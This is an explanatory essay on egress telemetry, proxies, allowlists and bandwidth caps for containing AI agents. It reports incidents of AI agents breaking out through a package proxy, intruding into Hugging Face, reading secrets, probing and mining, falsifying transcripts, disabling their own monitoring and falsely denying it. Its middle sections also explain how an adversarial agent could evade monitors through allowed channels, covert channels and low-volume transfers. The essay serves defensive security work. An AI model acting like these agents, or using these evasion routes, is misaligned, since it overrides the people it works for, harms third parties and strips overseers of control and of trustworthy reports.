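# Egress telemetry against a capable AI agent that hides in allowed traffic

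## What egress telemetry records about an AI agent

Egress telemetry is the record of traffic that leaves a network or a sandbox. It includes flow logs, name lookups, proxy logs and the audit logs of the services that receive the traffic. Organisations that run AI agents collect it to find out where an agent's traffic went, how much there was and, in some setups, what it contained.

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses again. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent by its access to a model, this loop, and its tools, such as a shell, a browser or the file system. A coding agent with a shell can run almost any command a programmer could. Operators therefore usually run it in a sandbox, which is a container or virtual machine that separates it from their other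 systems.

A sandbox with no network connection would need no egress telemetry, but many tasks fail without network access. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), agents need the network to install software packages that their work depends on and to interact with outside services. *Avalon-M1* (2026), an account of another model's training, describes switching off network access where possible, with exceptions for published packages and pre-trained models. The language model often runs on a different machine, so the agent's requests to it must also leave the sandbox.

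### How an allowlist and a proxy grant access

The usual compromise is an allowlist, a list of the only destinations the agent may contact. A proxy server between the sandbox and the internet enforces it.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a firewall of this kind for agents that run in automated build jobs. When the agent opens an encrypted web connection, rules in its container redirect the connection to the proxy. The proxy reads the domain name, checks it against a blocklist and then the allowlist, and either opens a tunnel to the destination or returns error code 403. The agent can't avoid the proxy by ignoring its proxy settings, because the redirection happens below the application level and a second set of rules on the host machine drops any traffic that would bypass the proxy.

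Allowlists tend to be long. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has internet access off by default, but users can turn on a preset list of 71 domains for source code and packages, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents under strict security policies, used a fixed list of 205 domains.

### One package download, record by record

Suppose an agent installs a package from a registry on its allowlist. The table lists the records the download leaves, in roughly chronological order.

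| Record | Shows | Omits |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup log | Domain name, time, machine, address returned | Repeat lookups; whether a connection followed |
| Flow log | Addresses, ports, packets, bytes, times, accepted or rejected | Domain, URL, content |
| Server name in the TLS handshake | Domain that the client requests | URL path, account, content |
| Proxy log without decryption | Domain, port, allowed or refused | URL path, content |
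| Proxy log with decryption | Full URL, method, headers | Request bodies, unless the operator turns them on |
| Service audit log | Account, action, file or project | Whatever the service's owner does not record or share |

A download starts with a query to the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a domain name into the numerical IP address of a server. In Amazon's cloud, each log entry records the domain name, the answer, the time and the machine that sent the query, according to AWS's *Resolver query logging* (2025). The resolver, which answers these queries, caches each answer for a while and doesn't log repeat queries that it answers from the cache. An agent that contacts one registry five hundred times in an hour may therefore leave only a few lines in the log.

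A flow log summarises the traffic between two addresses over a short window, by default up to ten minutes in AWS's *Flow log records*. The byte count is its most useful number for detecting leaks, because encryption does not hide it and each direction has its own record. But the log identifies a destination only by IP address and port, not by name. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which presents a security monitor for software engineering agents, notes that a package install and a transfer to an attacker's server both appear at this level as a connection to some IP address on port 443.

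A proxy further complicates the flow log because it appears as the destination of every flow from the sandbox and as the source of every flow beyond the proxy. An analyst needs the proxy's own log to link a sandbox to a destination. Flow logs also have gaps. AWS's *Flow log limitations* warns that the service may skip records when it runs short of capacity, and that it never logs traffic to Amazon's own DNS server.

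The client and server then set up encryption with Transport Layer Security (TLS). The client's first message, the ClientHello, normally carries the name of the requested server in plain text, because one machine may host many sites. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, calls this name perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted, and defines a standard that lets the client encrypt it too. TLS encrypts the URL path, headers and content whether or not the client encrypts the name.

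A proxy that does not decrypt traffic can therefore log little beyond the domain name. GitHub's *SSL Bump* compares the two modes of the company's firewall. In the default mode, the firewall logs only the domain and port, so the log entry for a package registry is the same whichever package the agent fetched. In the other mode, the firewall first installs a certificate in the sandbox so that the agent's programs accept the proxy in place of the real server. The proxy then decrypts each request, reads it and forwards it to the destination over a second encrypted connection. This lets the firewall log full URLs, which usually include the package's name and version.

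Sources disagree about whether to decrypt an agent's HTTPS traffic. GitHub's firewall is built for AI agents, yet its manual lists "running untrusted code or AI agents" among the cases where decryption is not appropriate. Anyone who obtained the certificate's private key could impersonate any HTTPS site for up to a day, and programs that insist on one particular certificate stop working. *Beam Model Technical Report* and *Avalon-M1* both describe proxies that decrypt traffic, which allows Avalon-M1's rules to match paths and methods. Much of the danger depends on where the key is stored. GitHub's tool keeps it in a temporary directory on the machine that also hosts the agent, and keeping it on a separate machine reduces the risk.

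Decryption does not guarantee a useful log, either. Broadcom's *Enable logging of HTTPS URL* addresses cases where the proxy decrypted the traffic but the access log showed no URLs, so customers had to add the fields to the log format. Forcepoint's *Squid format* defines the size field as the length of the reply to the client. This gives the size of a downloaded package, but for an upload it gives only the size of the server's acknowledgement, which does not help detect a leak.

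The last record is the service's own log. An organisation has this log if it runs a package proxy, an internal server that fetches and stores packages for machines without internet access. JFrog's *Access Log*, from the manual of one such product, shows a line with the action, the exact file, the user, the IP address and the type of credential, although the user in the sample is "anonymous". The product's request log also has columns for the length of the request and of the response. An analyst should check what these columns contain before adding them up, because the sample in JFrog's *Log Files Location and Naming* gives a request length of 1,219,373 for a HEAD request, which normally has no body.

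For downloads from a public registry, the operator depends on the data the registry shares. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* lists the main columns that Python's registry publishes for each download, including the time, project, version and installer. None of these identifies the customer, and local caches and mirrors distort the counts. A service that the agent uses through an account can provide more. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes log entries that show the action, that the actor is an agent, the session identifier and who started the session. These entries are searchable for 180 days. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced in July that customers can also stream a session's prompts, responses and tool calls. An investigator can read these session records alongside the network logs to learn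 why the agent made a request.

Network records alone do not reveal which program opened a connection. Canale and Soulis, who looked for unapproved agents on office computers, argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connecting to a service unrelated to AI. Even an ordinary package install holds a connection open while it runs commands. On a bench of 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. A detector that also used the identity of the remote service flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs. The whole bench ran on one workstation, so the result illustrates the problem more than it measures it. Sandboxes make attribution easier. In the system described in *Beam Model Technical Report*, the tunnels to the shared proxy carry the sandbox's identity, so each logged request can be traced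 to a known sandbox. It remains unclear whether the request came from the model or from a script inside a package.

### Baselines, alerts and errors

Exfiltration means moving data out of an environment without permission. Flow logs and proxy logs don't record the purpose of a transfer, so a monitor has to infer exfiltration, usually from a departure from a baseline, which is a statistical description of normal traffic. For example, an operator might find that sandboxes of one kind send at most 40 megabytes an hour to a code host, and set an alert for anything above 60.

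Such a rule can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an alert about harmless traffic, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless periods, sessions or responses that trigger one. A missed detection is exfiltration that triggers no alert. A lower threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports results for Agent-Sentry, a monitor that compares an agent's actions, rather than its network traffic, with a baseline from past runs. On two benchmarks of prompt injection, in which text planted in material the agent reads diverts it from its task, Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of the successful attacks and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. At the resulting false alarm rate of 4.9%, 1,000 harmless runs would produce 49 alerts. If there were also one hostile run among them, about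 one alert in 50 would be real.

### Blocking and telemetry

Telemetry reports a transfer to someone who must then act, whereas blocking stops the transfer itself. The same proxy can do both by refusing requests to forbidden domains, allowing permitted traffic, and logging both. *Avalon-M1* describes an "audit mode" without blocking, in which the proxy logs the traffic it would have denied but lets it through.

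AWS typically delivers a flow log five or ten minutes after the window closes, depending on where the operator stores it, but doesn't guarantee either time. With a ten-minute window, a transfer can be about twenty minutes old before anyone can look at it, while sending a stolen access key takes well under a second. If a flow log skips a record, the traffic still goes through, whereas the agent loses its connection if GitHub's proxy crashes.

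NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* gives some evidence of what blocking achieves. The company's red team, which attacks systems to test them, spent six months on various AI agents and repeatedly found missing egress controls. Where operators enforced narrow egress rules, the team had to do everything through the agent, which made its attacks slower and less reliable. But the team could often still get credentials out by persuading the agents to reveal them in the chat window.

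### Lampson's confinement problem

The chat window was a permitted channel, and leaks through permitted channels are an old problem. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be certain that the program passed none of the data to its owner. For example, the owner must receive a copy of the customer's bill, and the program can encode information about the data in that copy. A strict format for bills cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes "more far-reaching measures".

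Lampson sorted such routes into storage that an outsider can read later, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which are "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the machine's load. The term "covert channel" is now used more loosely for any route that carries information although nobody meant it to. An agent's request to an allowed registry is most like the bill, since it has a proper use and the agent decides what goes into it.

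Some capacity always remains because an agent can send information through its choice among allowed requests. If the proxy would accept any of N requests, and someone at the receiving end can tell which one the agent chose, each choice can carry up to log₂ N bits, and n choices can carry up to n log₂ N. The capacity is zero only if N is 1, which leaves the agent no choice, or if nobody at the receiving end can observe the choice. The agent can also choose when to send a request, so timing can carry information too.

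Lampson rejected total isolation, in which the program calls no other program, as "quite impractical". He proposed masking instead, in which the customer rather than the program determines everything that goes into the channel. An operator who chooses a sandbox's packages beforehand and fetches them itself masks that part of the traffic, but the agent then cannot fetch a package it turns out to need. Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 and, according to a lecture summary from Purdue University, concluded that closing covert channels imposes an unreasonable performance penalty. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested the less demanding option of limiting the channel's capacity.

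### Which claims the records can support

Unless records were skipped, proxy and flow logs together can support the claim that a particular sandbox contacted a particular registry shortly after two o'clock and sent it three megabytes. To name the package, an analyst needs decrypted URLs or the log of a package proxy.

The claim that an agent contacted nothing outside its allowlist also requires evidence that no traffic could bypass the proxy. *Permission Denied* tested each sandbox for this before the agent started. Some probes tried forbidden connections directly, some tried workarounds such as unusual ports, and others checked that permitted operations still worked.

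Encrypted traffic can indicate what kind of work an agent is doing. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that agent activity leaves recognisable signatures in packet sizes and timing alone. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) extends the approach to groups of agents and notes, from earlier research on websites, that laboratory performance may not carry over to realistic settings. These signatures describe how an activity's traffic usually looks, so an agent that knows them could try to imitate them.

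The claim that an agent exfiltrated nothing is much harder to support. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which describes a locked-down system for testing coding agents, acknowledges that allowing a domain opens up the whole service behind it, because the proxy checks where a connection goes but not what it carries. An agent could therefore send data to someone else's account on that service. Lampson had already observed that a customer whose data leaks will generally have no indication of it. A log without alerts is evidence against a leak of a given size, by an agent of a given skill, only to the extent that such a leak would have triggered an alert.

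## Deciding which agent to defend against: careless or adversarial

Whether a leak triggers an alert depends on how the agent behaves while it leaks. A careless agent oversteps its task without trying to hide this from its monitors. The defender assumes that an adversarial agent wants the forbidden outcome, such as getting a file out, and adapts to the monitoring it expects. "Wants" here means that the agent's actions keep working towards that outcome, whatever goes on inside the model. An operator can plan for an adversarial agent without believing that any current model is one.

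Many real cases fall between careless and adversarial. A persistent agent tries to finish its task and crosses a boundary when the permitted route fails. OpenAI's technical report on its Hugging Face incident (2026) describes an example from a training run in May. OpenAI had unintentionally given an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive without internet access. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to reach the internet by breaking into the package proxy, one of the few tools it had, but failed.

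| Agent | Wants | Knows of the monitoring | Adapts to it | Likely trace in egress telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | To do its task, with little regard for limits | Little, or ignores it | No | Refused connections, unfamiliar destinations, large transfers |
| Persistent | To finish its task, even across a boundary | What it learns when a control stops it | Where a control is in its way | Refusals, then traffic over another route |
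| Adversarial | The forbidden outcome itself | As much as it can infer, perhaps including thresholds | Yes, before it acts | Permitted destinations, volumes within the baseline |

The rows describe behaviour in a single run, so the same model can fit different rows in different runs. A network monitor can detect only what the last column describes, so a persistent agent may look like any other until a control blocks something it tries to do.

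### ROME and the firewall alerts at Alibaba

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained ROME, a model for coding and other work with tools, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a task. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. The alerts were for attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network and for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

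The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfigured egress control or an outside break-in. But the violations recurred over several runs, with no clear pattern in time. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their system telemetry and training records, and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. They also found in the model's logs that the agent had started the calls that led to the traffic. The agent's instructions didn't call for this, and its tasks didn't require it. In the most striking case, the agent opened a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let an outsider get in despite the firewall's rules for incoming traffic.

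Egress telemetry detected the behaviour, but attributing it to the agent required a second set of records. Without timestamped tool calls, an operator could have gone on looking for an intruder. The account doesn't include the number of alerts, the time it took to explain them, or an estimate of how much similar traffic passed without an alert.

Nothing in the account suggests that the agent disguised its traffic, so someone reading the firewall log would class it as careless. Its motive is less clear, because mining did not help with any task. *Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, but that label explains little.

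### Signals and responses in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access and got software through a package proxy, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote its own report on the break-in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and wrote an independent report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

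On May 26, agents in training used a flaw in the package proxy to reach the internet. Around the same time, more than six weeks before the intrusion, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the proxy as a message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report describes no action in response, and it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This was a failure of response, because people had seen the breach of the network boundary.

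On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the proxy. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many ports to see which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to the evaluation and found that the agents were using the proxy to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. Two days after the alert, agents were running their own code on the proxy.

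Detection worked on June 27, and the diagnosis was largely right, although the responders apparently missed the administrator rights. The decision to continue is easier to understand given that a test of hacking skill routinely produces port sweeps, so traffic that would be alarming elsewhere is normal there.

OpenAI's monitoring raised the next alert on July 5, only because the agents' heavy use of the proxy had accidentally made it unavailable late on July 4. Responders found the administrator-level compromise, nearly nine days after it began, and took the proxy offline the same day. They revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt proxy on July 6, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. The response was quick, but it repaired the software without dealing with the agents' behaviour. The responders to the June 27 alert had already identified the message board, but according to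 OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response were not aware of it or of how much it mattered.

Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on July 8, through another flaw in the proxy. On July 9, OpenAI's outbound controls refused one agent's attempt to connect, and the agent then went through the proxy instead. This is the persistent agent's trace from the table. OpenAI mentions no alert about the refusal.

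The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13. Agents used credentials they found exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 production workers, which process datasets, and to download four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI's chronology lists no alert from OpenAI between July 5 and July 19, so detection failed outright in this case.

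One transfer illustrates why egress records might not have helped much. On July 12, an agent used the proxy to bring a private 731-megabyte file into OpenAI's environment. The proxy's job was to bring in outside files, some of them large, so a flow log between the proxy and the sandbox would have shown little unusual. A record of the addresses the proxy contacted could have revealed more.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says that the company uses language models to sort its security telemetry, and that a correlation between several signals exposed the compromise. The agents had moved through its clusters over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this was not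 the case before. By the time it shut the agents out on July 13, most of their runs had ended. Wijk and colleagues think some unexpected process killed a large group of them early on July 12, so the attack faded partly by luck.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual calls to identity systems by accounts belonging to the package proxy. The calls were part of a separate attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

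On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's proxy server in its own investigation. Tracing the intrusion to its source therefore took an alert about a different attack and records from both companies.

Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that security experts were surprised that AI companies lacked the controls to see such escapes in real time. That fairly describes July 8 to July 13, but not the weeks before, when three signals reached OpenAI's staff and the agents' activity either continued or soon resumed.

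Much of the activity also went unread. OpenAI had software that checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but used it mainly on internal coding work and less on research runs like these. The company now believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI is judging its own product in hindsight, and the June 27 alert shows that an alert may not be enough even if it reaches the right people.

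### The dispute over concealment

OpenAI reported that these agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and logs, but it found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers", as opposed to automated graders. No attempt it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) drew a broader conclusion from the report, that the agents tried to hide in some cases.

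Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning, its commands and the results. In at least 96 of these, around 7%, the agent had succeeded in falsifying entries, for example a result that the recorded command had not produced. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement about its logs. The preparations for each falsification remained visible in the transcript, and every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, which may be what OpenAI had in mind. But the transcripts came from OpenAI, and the falsified entries made those logs inaccurate.

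The two reports agree much more closely about whom the agents meant to deceive. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents always said they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They put great effort into hiding from it, but OpenAI ran no such check, and it kept the reasoning in which the agents stated their intentions.

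Wijk and colleagues report that agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks at both companies. When Hugging Face refused connections from known relay servers, for instance, one agent looked for relays that might pass for home connections. The investigators call these efforts "fairly myopic" because the agents mostly worked around whatever check would block their next move. But neither report describes agents keeping their transfers small or slow to stay under a volume threshold. A simple explanation is that an agent notices a control that refuses its request but sees no sign of a flow log.

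Reasoning about evading humans was rare and weak in the transcripts. The clearest examples were bland, misleading descriptions that agents attached to malicious changes at Hugging Face. The investigators acknowledge that this finding is limited. The transcripts were so long that they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They also agreed with OpenAI to leave the effectiveness of its safeguards out of scope, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. An agent that hid well from people would also have been harder to find in such a search.

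### What the agents were after

The evidence suggests that the agents acted out of persistence. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and many of these may be impossible. Yet these tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board. Agents also became more likely to join in the longer they worked.

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several reasons, and nobody checked the labels in detail. Still, few of the motives had much to do with Hugging Face itself. The agents moved its data because they hoped to find something there that would get them a passing score.

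The agents generally understood that this was out of bounds. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none did. The investigators also cite METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which similarly found that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks.

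A harmless motive is only partly reassuring. An agent with such a motive is less likely to look for secrets to send out when its task doesn't call for them. But if the task seems to require an outside resource, the agent has a reason to get past whatever blocks access to it, which can include the monitoring.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), which carries an ABC News report, describes two cases from OpenAI's internal coding work. In the first, an agent had been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat system. It took this instruction to cover automatic alerts to the security team, and switched them off on October 3, 2026. In the second, which OpenAI discovered on October 6, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version,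 then falsely told the user that it had not.

Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards before interpreting routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggests this could be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* calls the behaviour deceptive. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. The false denial is the hardest part to explain as over-persistence, though one case is too few to show a tendency. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI also saw several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

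The alerts stop whether an agent removes a monitor to hide or because it misread an instruction, so an operator can't tell the motive from the record. Flow logs that a cloud provider collects outside the sandbox are harder for an agent to switch off than code in its own project. But agents read sensor credentials on July 19, which suggests that the logs are not entirely out of reach.

Evidence from newer models doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the company's Sol model. But Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. The lower count may therefore mean that Astra misbehaves less,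 or that the monitor misses more of what it does. Transformer reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in an environment like those behind the summer's incidents, Astra wrote malicious code and attempted social engineering to solve a task.

### From careless agents to adversarial ones

It is tempting to take a good record against past incidents as evidence of protection in general. A small calculation shows why this doesn't work. Suppose agents can send data out by several routes. Let pᵢ be the share of past incidents that used route i, and dᵢ the chance that a leak by that route triggers an alert. The detection rate over past incidents is then an average:

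D(careless) = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

The weights reflect the routes that agents happened to take while thinking about something else. An adversarial agent that knows the monitoring will take the route with the lowest chance of an alert, so long as that route can carry its data:

D(adversarial) = the smallest dᵢ

Suppose 90% of past incidents involved a direct connection to a forbidden address, which triggers an alert 99% of the time. The other 10% went through an allowed service, where only 5% of leaks trigger an alert. The detection rate over past incidents is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.05, or almost 90%, but it is 5% against an adversarial agent that always uses the allowed service.

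Data from more incidents of the same kind would make the 90% more precise but would not change the 5%. The 90% is probably too high, because an operator's records leave out the leaks that nobody noticed. An agent will rarely know every dᵢ, so the detection rate will usually fall between the two figures. The ExploitGym agents, for example, badly misjudged how OpenAI would check their work. But an agent can also learn by trying, and a control that refuses requests gives it feedback.

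The signals in the Hugging Face incident are consistent with this. Staff happened to see an agent misusing the proxy, and a port sweep, an overloaded server and odd calls to identity systems set off the three alerts. None of these four signals was an alert about data leaving, and an agent that only wanted to send a file out through a permitted service could have avoided them all. The incident is good evidence that alerts catch noisy agents and that organisations may fail to act on those alerts, but it hardly tests egress telemetry against an agent that hides.

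ROME is closer to a test, because the firewall did flag outbound traffic. But that traffic was mining and probing, which are familiar enough for a managed firewall to recognise, and the agent made no visible effort to disguise it.

### The reply that no real agent is consistently adversarial

One can object that planning for an adversarial agent wastes effort because real agents don't behave like one. The agents in the Hugging Face incident weren't disciplined adversaries. They hid from a scorer that didn't exist and wrote down their plans. One decided not to join because the attack was malicious, and another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering. On this view, if hiding takes constant care, real agents will make mistakes, and alerts designed for careless agents will catch them.

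How much this helps depends on how often the agent has to send something. Suppose it slips with probability q each time, that every slip triggers an alert, and that the slips are independent. The chance of at least one alert in k transfers is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each transfer has a 10% chance of triggering an alert, an agent that needs 20 transfers has an 88% chance of triggering at least one, compared with 10% for an agent that needs a single transfer. The 88% figure is optimistic because it assumes that mistakes are independent, while copies of one model share habits and may all avoid the same mistake. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it.

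Training can also change an agent's carelessness, which the objection treats as fixed. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing became more common over one of the training runs behind its research model, partly because it sometimes earned a reward. If avoiding alerts helped an agent finish its tasks, training could reward that too, producing an agent that hides from the monitor even though it never had the goal of leaking anything.

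An operator can choose the assumption that suits each purpose without deciding what agents are really like. For everyday alerting, it makes sense to plan for careless and persistent agents, because they resemble the agents in the documented cases and the alerts do catch some of them. The adversarial assumption is justified where one leak would do lasting damage, as with a signing key or an unreleased model. It is also the right one whenever somebody wants to conclude from a log with nothing suspicious in it that no data has left. Even under that assumption, some secrets are easier to protect than others, because an agent can send a signing key in one request but not the weights of a large model.

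## Working out how much data would have to leave

The payload is the data that would have to leave, measured in bytes, and its size decides whether a limit on traffic volume is any use. An agent that hides well can disguise a transfer, but it still has to send enough bytes to carry the information. The least time this takes is

time = payload ÷ permitted rate

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training. A trillion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) each take up 2 terabytes. Sending them out at 1 megabyte per second would take about 23 days. A 32-byte cryptographic key, by contrast, fits in a single request.

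| Payload | Size | Time at 1 MB per second | Time at 10 kB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, a trillion parameters at 16 bits | 2 TB | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| Fine-tuning adapter (assumed size) | 2 GB | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| File from the Hugging Face incident | 731 MB | 12 minutes | 20 hours |
| Source code (assumed size) | 100 MB | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Archive from the Hugging Face incident | 16 MB | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |
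| One-page research finding | 3 kB | 3 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Key | 32 bytes | 0.03 milliseconds | 3 milliseconds |

A fine-tuning adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. The table's figure is based on an adapter with a thousandth as many parameters as the trillion-parameter model, though adapters vary widely in size. An adapter is useless without its base model, but if anyone can download the base model, the adapter may be the only part worth stealing.

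Both files from the Hugging Face incident belonged to CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. According to OpenAI, an agent downloaded the private 16-megabyte archive, encrypted it, and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset on Hugging Face. At 1 MB per second, that upload would take about 16 seconds, less than many package installs. The 731-megabyte file was inbound traffic for OpenAI, so a limit on the company's outbound traffic would have applied only to the request for the file. Hugging Face could have limited its own outbound traffic, but it sends out large files as a normal part of its business.

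The quantity to estimate is the smallest amount of data that would be useful to someone. Source code and datasets are valuable in parts. During the same incident, one agent read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset, which may be enough to answer ten test questions. But half of a model's weights has far less than half the value of the full set. A volume limit can therefore protect weights by keeping a thief from ever getting all of them, but it only slows the loss of a dataset.

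### How a bandwidth cap works

A bandwidth cap is an enforced limit on how much data can leave per unit of time, regardless of its content. A volume alert doesn't stop the transfer, and the flow logs it relies on can be about twenty minutes late. In twenty minutes, a 10-gigabit link can carry 1.5 TB, three quarters of the weights in the example. Under a cap of 1 MB per second, only 1.2 GB, or 0.06% of the weights, can leave before the alert arrives.

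A cap also applies equally to careless and adversarial agents. The minimum transfer time depends only on the payload size and the rate, so an agent that discovers the exact cap learns only how long it has to wait.

Software limits usually allow short bursts, because normal traffic is uneven. A common design gives the sender an allowance that refills at R bytes per second and can hold at most B bytes. In any period of t seconds, the most that can leave is

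B + R × t

If B is 1 GB, the source code and both CyberGym files could leave at full speed, and the limit would slow only larger payloads. An operator who reads only the refill rate from a configuration file will therefore overestimate the protection.

Where a rate limit is enforced also matters, because whoever administers a machine can change a limit set in its software. The ExploitGym agents gained administrator rights on OpenAI's package proxy, so they could have changed a limit in the proxy's own configuration. A limit enforced by a separate device, or by a link that physically can't carry more data, holds even if the agent controls every computer behind it. An engineer can also test such a limit by trying to push more data through.

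### Hardware limits in the SL5 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) makes a hardware limit the last line of defence for model weights. It is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers at AI companies. Security Level 5 (SL5), a term from the RAND Corporation, means protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers.

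The draft adds guidance to SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", a control in the US government's standard catalogue, NIST SP 800-53. The original control requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and run exfiltration tests, and lists techniques such as comparing traffic with expected volumes. The SL5 guidance keeps such monitoring but adds a hardware-enforced limit on traffic leaving a weight enclave, an isolated group of machines with access to the most sensitive models. The limit should prevent theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected".

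Organisations set the limit according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect, and the draft doesn't suggest a number. It states that the method depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where they aren't, the organisation needs other controls. An organisation can stay under a low limit by moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, removing the model's written reasoning from its responses, or sending out only aggregated results.

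Transfers too large for the link must leave on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this would make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. The hardware also doesn't limit what leaves on these media, so their safety depends on the people and procedures around them.

The draft has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, although it treats them as a form of insider threat and says defences against states are likely to address much of the same threat. It places experiments run by AI models outside the weight enclaves, on a wider network without external connections. An agent there would have to break into an enclave, get the weights past the limit, and then find a way off the wider network.

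### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic already had egress bandwidth controls on the environments that hold its model weights when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the controls "preliminary" and more experimental than the other new measures, many of which were standard practice elsewhere. Security systems could also block traffic when bandwidth use was unusual, so the controls combined a limit with detection.

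Anthropic expected its limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal weights before being detected, which implies that they weren't yet that low. But to set any limit, the company had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, and this had already improved its detection and response. The standard behind the controls covered criminals, corporate spies and basic insiders, but not elite state attackers or sophisticated insiders. Its list of threat actors did not include the company's own models.

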